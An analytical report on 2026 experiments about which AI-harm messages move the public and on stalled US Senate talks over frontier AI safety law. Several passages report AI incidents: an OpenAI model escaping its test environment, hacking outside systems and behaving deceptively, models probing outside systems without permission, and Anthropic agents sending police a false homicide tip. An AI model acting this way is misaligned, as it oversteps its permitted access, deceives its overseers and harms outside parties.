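In a March 2026 trial, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. The researchers preregistered the trial, recording their plan in advance. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests a relative scale, so the 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of readers were ready to act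 on extinction.

This is apparently the British study that Andrew Ng cited when he accused campaigners of searching for alarming messages. Social Change Lab's funding proposal for such experiments, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, posted on Manifund, lists the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund among the group's general funders. Support from a climate funder could be a source of bias when environmental harm ranks first, although preregistration leaves less room to steer a result.

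### Why the studies disagree about jobs

The jobs argument came first in the American test but did only moderately well in the British one. Part of the reason is that the American test did not include an environmental warning, so that argument could not outrank jobs there. In both studies, the jobs argument did far better than the extinction argument.

The tasks also differed. Comparing short messages side by side favours subjects people are already thinking about, and Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and living costs had made jobs one of them. The British participants read about a harm and then considered what they would do about it. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw a threat to their own job as a political matter, and thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. When the harm comes from a data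 centre or a polluting power station, people can blame someone else and can often attend a meeting about it.

The results may also depend on the country and date of the experiment. American workers generally have weaker legal protection than Europeans, so losing a job can hurt them more. News also shifts the results quickly. During the British trial, anger about child safety surged in the written answers in the week when the chatbot Grok made headlines for generating sexual images of real people. A campaign that chooses its argument from last year's ranking may therefore be relying on outdated results.

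### From belief to policy

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that warned of catastrophe, described present harms or praised AI's benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but didn't distract them from present harms, which remained their greater concern. The main result is about worry, which may or may not lead people to support a particular law.

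In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested how claims about AI's environmental effects influence views on policy. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a text about AI's environmental benefits, a text about its environmental harms, or no text. All participants then answered the same questions on scales from −100 to 100. Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council funded the research.

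| Question | Average with no text | Effect of the text on costs | Effect of the text on benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for the environment? | 9 | −29 | +21 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | 42 | +5 | −4 (not statistically clear) |
| Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling | Not stated | −6 (depends on the statistical model) | +15 |

The warning changed beliefs by 29 points but support for regulation by only 5, possibly because many people already favoured regulation. The 5-point change was only just statistically significant in the one-sided test that Brodeur and colleagues used. That test is legitimate because they had predicted the direction in advance, but the result would narrowly miss the standard threshold in the more usual two-sided test.

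The text on benefits had a much larger effect on support for subsidies. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this is because both the text and the subsidy were about energy-efficient buildings. If that is right, a disputed claim raises support most for a policy that obviously follows from it. A forecast that humans will lose control of AI would then raise support for requiring an off switch more than for a rule about consumer complaints.

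*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports another preregistered experiment, conducted in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician about automation, AI and jobs, or read nothing. The Province of Bolzano in Italy supported the research, and the Rockwool Foundation pays one author's salary.

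Among people who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they would sign one of three petitions. The statements changed those figures as follows:

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No clear change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less likely to mobilise. The balanced and optimistic statements had this effect, but the pessimistic one, which most resembles a campaigner's speech, did not detectably reduce mobilisation. It also had a limited effect on specifics. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation and redistribution, perhaps because reading any politician on the subject made people think that something should be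 done.

When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy preferences between the groups. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government had happened in between, and one short text was unlikely to influence people as much as those events.

### Support under different wordings

The AI Policy Institute, which researches the risks of advanced AI, paid for and published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters. The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support was lowest, at 59%, for having the government check leading models for threats to national security, and highest, at 78%, when voters had to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation.

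The eight questions described different policies, so the 19-point range doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. Support also depended on the alternative offered. Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, but beat a ban on more powerful AI by only 66% to 21%. Voters choosing between that ban and no regulation preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. Campaigns for the ban and for mandatory standards could therefore each quote a result showing majority support.

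Opinion on data centres followed the same pattern. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, 57% wanted to ban data centres locally. This fell to 38% when the alternative included safety standards, transparency and help for workers, including retraining. Some opponents would apparently accept a local data centre in return for AI rules, though the offer of retraining may account for part of the drop.

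One question combined a disputed claim, that the risk of losing control of AI is serious, with a demand that Congress ensure someone addresses it. Agreement was 84%, almost the same as the 86% who wanted a guaranteed off switch in a question that included no forecast. The claim evidently didn't drive many people away. But respondents who agreed with only one part had no way to say so, and voters give up nothing by asking Congress to "address" a risk.

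In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked people to choose between policies that involved trade-offs. They showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical regulations whose features varied at random. Proposals that prioritized safety were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than proposals that prioritized innovation. The gap was larger among people who considered AI risky, while left-right ideology made no difference. The experiment varied what the regulations did, but not the reasons given for them.

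### The Engagious dial tests

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is the most useful study for a campaign choosing its argument, but also one of the least rigorous. It describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. Engagious, an American research firm, doesn't give the number of participants or their scores, or name its client.

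The firm expected a script to work best if it started with what people already disliked about AI and used the trust this earned to introduce larger dangers. The final version had four parts:

1. Present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, loss of privacy and "dehumanization".
2. An emerging problem, in the form of a real incident.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI becoming a threat by itself.
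4. Six government measures, which the script said were necessary because the leading companies were not taking safety seriously.

The six measures were tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy, mandatory incident reporting, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, stronger export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more local say over data centres.

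In the first round, participants supported all six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The script had told everyone that AI might cause a catastrophe, and those who didn't believe it still wanted the measures, so the claim drove away few supporters. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether a disputed claim reduces support.

Someone who dismissed the catastrophe could still support the measures out of concern for children, jobs and privacy, which the script had just discussed. The final step rested on the companies' conduct, which requires no forecast. Some of the measures, such as a say over local data centres, hardly depend on AI being dangerous. Because the script offered these alternative arguments, its success is little evidence of how a speech would do if superintelligence were the only reason it gave for the law. Engagious also didn't test a version without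 the catastrophe, which might have won even more support.

In the first round, the attempt to make catastrophe believable failed. The script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, on the theory that people who run AI companies should know. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Between the rounds, details emerged of an OpenAI model that had escaped its closed test environment, hacked outside systems and behaved deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reported that the account had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that the dangers seemed plausible in August, though they had sounded like scaremongering in July.

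Listeners could doubt a billionaire's forecast indefinitely, but the escape had already happened, and they had to deal with it as supporters of the death penalty had to deal with each exoneration. The escape did not prove the rest of the script. A model that breaks into computers is far less dangerous than one that threatens humanity, and listeners still had to infer the larger threat themselves.

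It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the incident, because Engagious made other changes that could have helped. It dropped the executives, which may have improved the response among conservatives because they heard less from Altman. It also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising. Participants had disliked the old claim because those who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber.

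The evidence for the script's order is even weaker. Engagious does not describe any group that heard about the future first, or about the incident without the present problems. The firm started with the theory that present harms should come first, and its final script worked, but the same material might have worked in another order.

The danger may not have to be real to persuade people. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a study in which the most compelling story about AI risk had an identifiable victim, killed or injured by a nerve agent that AI had designed. That story was invented, while the others came from news reports. Vividness may also partly explain the results from the Engagious groups. Real incidents are still the better choice for a campaign, because opponents can't dismiss them as fiction if the campaign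 describes them accurately.

Participants also raised objections that a bill's sponsors will face again, none of them about whether AI is dangerous. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" as an idea but accepted specific measures more readily. Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States restrained itself, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the measures but doubted that anyone would enforce them, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators".

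Engagious also tested an opposing script, full of promises about health, food, economic growth and tireless AI tutors for children. Participants didn't believe much of it. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a British study by the consultancy Teneo, found something similar in a randomised survey of 2,004 adults. A modest promise of shorter waiting times and better care in the National Health Service improved AI's image more than grand visions of a transformed society did. Grand claims seem to weaken the optimists' case as well. But because participants doubted the opposing script, Engagious tested the safety script only against a weak alternative. A speech about compliance costs for small companies might have countered it more effectively.

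If people support the six measures without fearing catastrophe, raising that fear helps a campaign only if it has some other benefit. It could make supporters care more, help the measures survive an attack, or win support for stronger ones such as a pause. Engagious reports on none of these effects. For a campaign that wants only the six measures, citing present problems may be enough.

### Why concern, support and action differ

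People can agree that losing control of AI is a serious risk, as 84% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute did, and still rank it last among reasons to sign a petition. Acting on a risk takes more time than agreeing that it is serious, and most people have more pressing worries to spend that time on. In a five-country survey by Seismic in June 2025, the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

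Concern about AI and support for regulating it don't always go together. The Engagious participants wanted incident reporting without fearing a catastrophe, much as people support fire inspections without expecting a fire. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, belief changed by 29 points but support changed by 5. Someone may accept that AI uses too much energy and still think regulators would make things worse.

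The drop from support to action is larger. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, about 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on Change.org, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. Participants had to wait until the end of the survey, follow a link and sign in public. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment shows which statement made people willing to sign but not which one led them to sign. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

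In Social Change Lab's study, a much higher share of participants, more than a quarter, signed a real petition for AI regulation. They had spent time reading about harms, and signing may have taken less effort. The gap between 3% and a quarter suggests that people's willingness to sign a petition is not fixed.

The most frightening subject isn't always the one people are most willing to act on. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports research by Social Change Lab in which AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern, and infers that warfare is the most likely to prompt protest. But environmental harm came first on Social Change Lab's index of willingness to act. This may be because British voters can object to a planning application but can do little about an autonomous drone.

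Trippenbach and colleagues hope that people who mobilise over chatbots and children will end up supporting independent audits and safety tests that also guard against catastrophe. They admit that such a campaign might win only age limits for chatbots. No experiment has tested whether people move from the first demand to the second. Testing this would require following the same people over time, and the two-month follow-up by Battiston and colleagues suggests that a single message would do little to bring about the change.

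### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned people to see the same demand with or without a disputed premise. Trippenbach and colleagues compared warnings that had no fixed demand attached. Battiston and colleagues changed the forecast and the promised policies together. Brodeur and colleagues came closest, because everyone in their experiment answered the same question about regulation. But they didn't present the regulation as resting on the environmental claim, and no participant saw a different argument for it.

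A direct test would describe one law to everyone, such as annual independent audits of frontier AI companies, in identical words. Only the reasons would vary, at random:

| Group | Reason given for the audits |
|---|---|
| Law only | None |
| Self-interest | Companies should not be the only judges of their own safety |
| Catastrophe | AI may soon escape human control |
| Either reason | Both of the above, with a statement that each is enough |
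| Joint argument | AI may soon escape control and companies will hide the danger, so outsiders must check |

A week or two before showing participants the messages, the researchers would ask them how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Asking afterwards would spoil the comparison, because the messages change beliefs. The researchers could then look only at the doubters. If 60% of doubters support audits in the self-interest group and 54% do in the either-reason group, mentioning catastrophe has lost the campaign a tenth of the doubters who would otherwise have supported audits. The coalition arithmetic depends on this departure rate, which nobody has measured so far. The joint-argument group would show how much further support falls when listeners think they must accept every argument.

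Reliably detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would require about 1,500 doubters in each group. If seven in ten people are doubters, five groups would require about 11,000 participants, roughly as many as Battiston and colleagues surveyed. Detecting a ten-point fall would require a quarter as many.

The experiment should measure action as well as support. Participants could receive a link to send a real message to their representative, to test whether the catastrophe argument wins fewer but more active supporters. Half of the participants could then read an opponent's claim that the law is based on science fiction, since opponents will make that claim anyway. Adding the OpenAI incident to half of the catastrophe messages would test Engagious' main finding. A second survey two months later would show whether any effects lasted.

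The experiment would work for voters but not for legislators, because too few legislators can be surveyed. Teneo surveyed 102 British members of Parliament. An experiment that split them into two groups could reliably detect only a difference of about 27 points or more, which is larger than any effect on policy support in these experiments.

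## Writing federal AI law with a divided coalition in 2026

Many of the groups that stopped Congress from banning state AI laws in 2025 spent the following year asking it for a federal law. Stopping the ban took a vote to delete one clause, and Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* counted 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, among the people asking for that vote. They could ask for it without discussing what an AI law should contain, but a coalition that wants a new law has to discuss its contents.

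### Why writing a law is harder

A law on frontier AI has to specify the harm it is meant to prevent, set a threshold for which models it covers, and choose who tests them and who acts on a bad result. Congress also has to decide whether to override state AI laws. A parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about extinction can both oppose a ban on state laws. But a federal law that covers only chatbots or only mass deaths would address just one of their concerns.

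Opponents of a bill need only one objection each and can object for different reasons, while supporters have to accept every important clause, much as listeners to a joint argument have to accept every premise. Suppose 80 senators want some law on frontier AI, and four choices (the harm, the tester, the penalty and the fate of state laws) are each unacceptable to 15% of them, independently. Only about 42 senators would accept the whole bill, far short of the 60 votes that most bills need. This estimate is too low because senators accept clauses they dislike in exchange for clauses they want. But that trading takes time, and senators didn't need to do it to delete the ban.

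If Congress does nothing, existing law stays in place. That helped defenders of state laws in 2025, and in 2026 it helped companies and officials who preferred voluntary promises to a federal law.

### The letter of 16 September

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they assert that the most advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They ask for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further.

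About eight of the organisations work mainly on AI, including the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The other 12 are more surprising and include Common Cause, which campaigns on elections and government ethics; the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports; Public Citizen; and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

Earlier safety letters came from a narrower group. Scientists and technology executives dominated the two public statements of 2023, and AI safety groups, student societies and small technology firms made up most of SB 1047's registered supporters in June 2024. The new letter's individual signers still come largely from that movement. They include Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*.

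Yet the list is much shorter than that of the more than 140 organisations that signed a single letter against the ban on state laws. The AFL-CIO, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals opposed the ban, but none signed the September letter. They may have disliked its sentence about existential risk, and may also have had no time to consider the letter, since it appeared six days after news of serious Senate talks.

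The letter gives senators reasons to support its demands that don't depend on its most disputed claim, which is about extinction. The signers argue that technology companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules" and that AI companies have repeatedly released products that endanger users. A senator who finds the extinction claim absurd could accept these arguments and vote for all three demands. But an organisation could not sign the letter without endorsing that claim, although the word "plausibly" makes it easier to accept.

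The signers also left out most of the choices that make a law hard to write. They named no agency, threshold or penalty and endorsed no bill. They called their demands a minimum, so Bourgon, whose institute wants to shut down frontier development, could sign alongside Consumer Reports. They asked for "the government" to set the standards while the president was calling the danger a hoax.

### Had the claim become less disputed?

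The range of signers may have widened because events had made the claim easier to believe. The letter cites a summer of incidents involving AI agents and several whistleblowers. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes disclosures by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic that month and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives".

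Some of the best evidence for this explanation comes from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. In its *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025), the group's director opposed a new attempt to block state laws, arguing that AI products were killing people, discriminating against vulnerable communities and raising energy bills. Ten months later, the group signed a letter about existential risk.

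Other signers seem to have been part of an earlier alliance. Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March, which included a conditional ban on superintelligence. Encode had sponsored SB 1047 in 2024. Some groups may also have signed mainly to protect state laws, which the Senate's draft would have overridden, and accepted the sentence about existential risk to do so.

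The incidents probably mattered, since the signers opened their case with them. A better test would be whether groups like Common Cause repeat the claim in their own statements when no state law is at stake.

The incidents also support part of the claim much better than all of it. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic revealed in October that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. These incidents make it hard to maintain that companies always control their agents, but such failures are a long way from extinction.

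### What the proposals would do

The senators and companies drafting federal rules disagreed about nearly every choice a law has to make:

| Proposal | Harm it names | Who tests the models | What could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Loss of control and weapons, but also damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets | Department of Energy | A ban on deploying it outside the testing programme |
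| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Catastrophic risks | In dispute | A government order, which the company could challenge in court |
| Cantwell's framework | Catastrophic risks, including loss of control | Government and outside groups | Undecided |
| Anthropic's draft | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from certain causes | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A court order, if the risk is foreseeable and imminent |

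Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced their bill in September 2025. It would fine companies at least $1 million a day for deploying one of the largest models without taking part in the testing programme. It would also require the Department of Energy to study ways of dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation.

The bill's long list of harms gives people with different worries a reason to support it, but it would make the testers' job harder. They can check in a laboratory whether a model helps someone make a weapon, but not whether it will damage the labour market, because that depends on what employers do with it.

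A year later, the two senators used the incidents to ask for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they wrote that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about whether AI agents could damage computer systems, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough. A colleague could accept the second claim, about who should check AI, without accepting the first, about what AI can do.

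The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026, would block some state laws for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet of significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour. After the September warnings, the sponsors promoted its narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act.

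A simpler idea, an off switch for AI, attracted members of both parties. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had a House bill requiring one, and Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, prepared his own. The idea needs little explanation because it follows directly from a fear of losing control. Still, neither Kennedy's bill nor Hawley's had a date for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

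### Where the Senate talks stalled

The most promising talks involved Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that sources had told Semafor the three senators' bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, attributes the push largely to the resignation at Anthropic.

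*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms Reuters learned from aides and others close to the talks. Companies would have a duty to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophes, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing.

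Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the negotiations and raised concerns as soon as they became public. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described the disagreement as being over how far to go. The talks had stalled by 29 September. Everett and Gold (2026) doubted that senators could even introduce a bill before the election, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

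In October, the three senators came close to agreement again. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* cites a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold. Anthropic wanted companies to publicly disclose their systems' risks, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to seek court orders against models. Punchbowl relied on unnamed sources, who may have had reasons to blame the company.

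#### Facts, remedies or politics?

Some of the disagreement was about facts. On 14 September, Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a hoax. Thune disagreed, telling Axios, "I do think that the threats are real." But he thought Trump was "not really dug in" against safety rules (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*).

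Trump's actions partly support Thune. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that commits participating companies to internal controls and independent external auditors. He thus accepted a version of the audit demand two weeks after dismissing the main fear behind it. But the accord was voluntary and did not give the government power to block a model. It may even have weakened the case for a law, because senators could now say the companies had already agreed to audits.

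The factual dispute among the negotiators was narrower. Cruz said he was working on catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Cantwell's framework also covers loss of control and agents that escape their test environments, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). So people who agree that AI is dangerous may still disagree about which dangers the law should cover.

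The dangers a law covers affect who should do the testing. One of Cantwell's committee aides suggested that weapons tests might need national security experts, while outside groups might be better at testing whether AI agents deceive the people running them. Those outside groups would be less necessary under a law limited to weapons.

People seem to have disagreed more about remedies than about facts. Anthropic has warned about catastrophe for years, but it objected to one of the government powers in the Senate's draft. Anthropic's own draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model only if there was a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of the harms in the table, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

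The thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion also appear in California's SB 53, where they help define the risks that companies must plan for and report, but in Anthropic's draft they limit when the government may act. "Imminent" might be the hardest part to prove, because officials would need to show that a disaster was close before it began. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the draft could make it harder to block dangerous models than it is under existing law. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would reconsider the thresholds and change the language on preemption.

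OpenAI, by contrast, was the most supportive of the Senate talks, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked Congress to prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection". The two companies could accept similar warnings about AI and still want different laws.

Preemption would have remained an obstacle even if everyone had agreed about the danger. The Senate's draft would have overridden state AI laws, and Cruz wanted any federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of them. The organisations behind the September letter refused to give up strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

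Timing and party politics made all these disagreements harder to resolve. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) reported in July that the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left that year. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on children's safety. House Speaker Mike Johnson then signalled that the House would not act on AI before leaving for six weeks.

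Some Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Democrats also had a reason to wait, because they could expect more seats after the election, but Klobuchar publicly urged Congress to act at once. The record doesn't show how many votes were lost to each cause, since the negotiators never published a bill for senators to vote on. I think the negotiators were divided mainly over remedies and preemption, and Trump's opposition gave other Republicans little reason to help them finish.

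### Stronger demands and lighter ones

Progressives in Congress wanted far more than the Senate negotiators were discussing. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Representative Ro Khanna proposed a new federal agency, certification of new models and criminal penalties for companies. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that another House Democrat circulated a draft on the day Cantwell released her framework that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers.

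These plans depend on the disputed claims to very different degrees. A parent whose child was injured by an AI product can want the right to sue without expecting superintelligence, but the case for a pause depends on some forecast of serious danger. Sanders's bill might make mandatory audits look moderate by comparison, but it might also help opponents portray every safety bill as a first step towards a ban. There is no good evidence yet on which effect is larger.

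Outside Congress, progressive groups pressured candidates. Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). This commitment is easier to get than a vote on a bill, because a candidate can promise regulation before anyone has decided who will enforce it.

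The case for lighter rules rests on both innovation and what can become law. Johnson told CNN that Congress should not "smother American innovation" with burdensome regulation. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that the president, who prefers light regulation, could veto any bill. Londono sees this as a chance to address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

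That is a reasonable argument for starting with a modest law, but much depends on whether it preempts state laws. A weak federal law, for example on company safety plans, adds some protection if it leaves state laws in place. If it replaces stricter state laws, it could leave people with less protection than they had before.

### The position after the midterms

Congress had enacted none of these safety proposals by 1 December 2026. Before the election, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Electricity costs are a problem people can recognise whatever they think of AI, but agreement on the problem had not produced a strong remedy.

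Democrats will control both houses from 3 January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. If they all vote together, they will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Trump's opinion will still matter a great deal, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. With everyone voting, a united Democratic party would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to do that.

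Democrats also disagree about who should write the bill, which politicians can do even if they agree completely about AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee with the House, but he lost the contest for party leader to Schumer, who hasn't taken a public position on the proposal.

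Investigations will be easier than legislation. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks Democrats' promises to investigate AI companies, data centres, surveillance and the industry's ties to the White House. A Democratic committee majority can demand documents without Republican votes or the president's signature, and its members don't have to agree on a remedy first. The documents could help settle some factual disputes, such as how often models have escaped their tests.

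Meanwhile, states have been passing the kinds of laws that Congress could not. In July, Illinois required outside audits of AI models, with public support from both Anthropic and OpenAI (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). In September, California created systems for certifying independent evaluators and registering AI auditors. Governor Newsom also signed a No Robo Bosses Act after vetoing an earlier version in 2025.

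State legislators had some advantages over Congress. Democrats controlled both legislatures and both governorships, and a state doesn't have to decide whether to override the laws of the other 49. Democrats won full control of six more states in November, so more audit laws may follow. Companies would have more reason to want a single federal standard with each new state law. The groups behind the September letter would also have more to lose if Congress overrode those laws with a weak standard.
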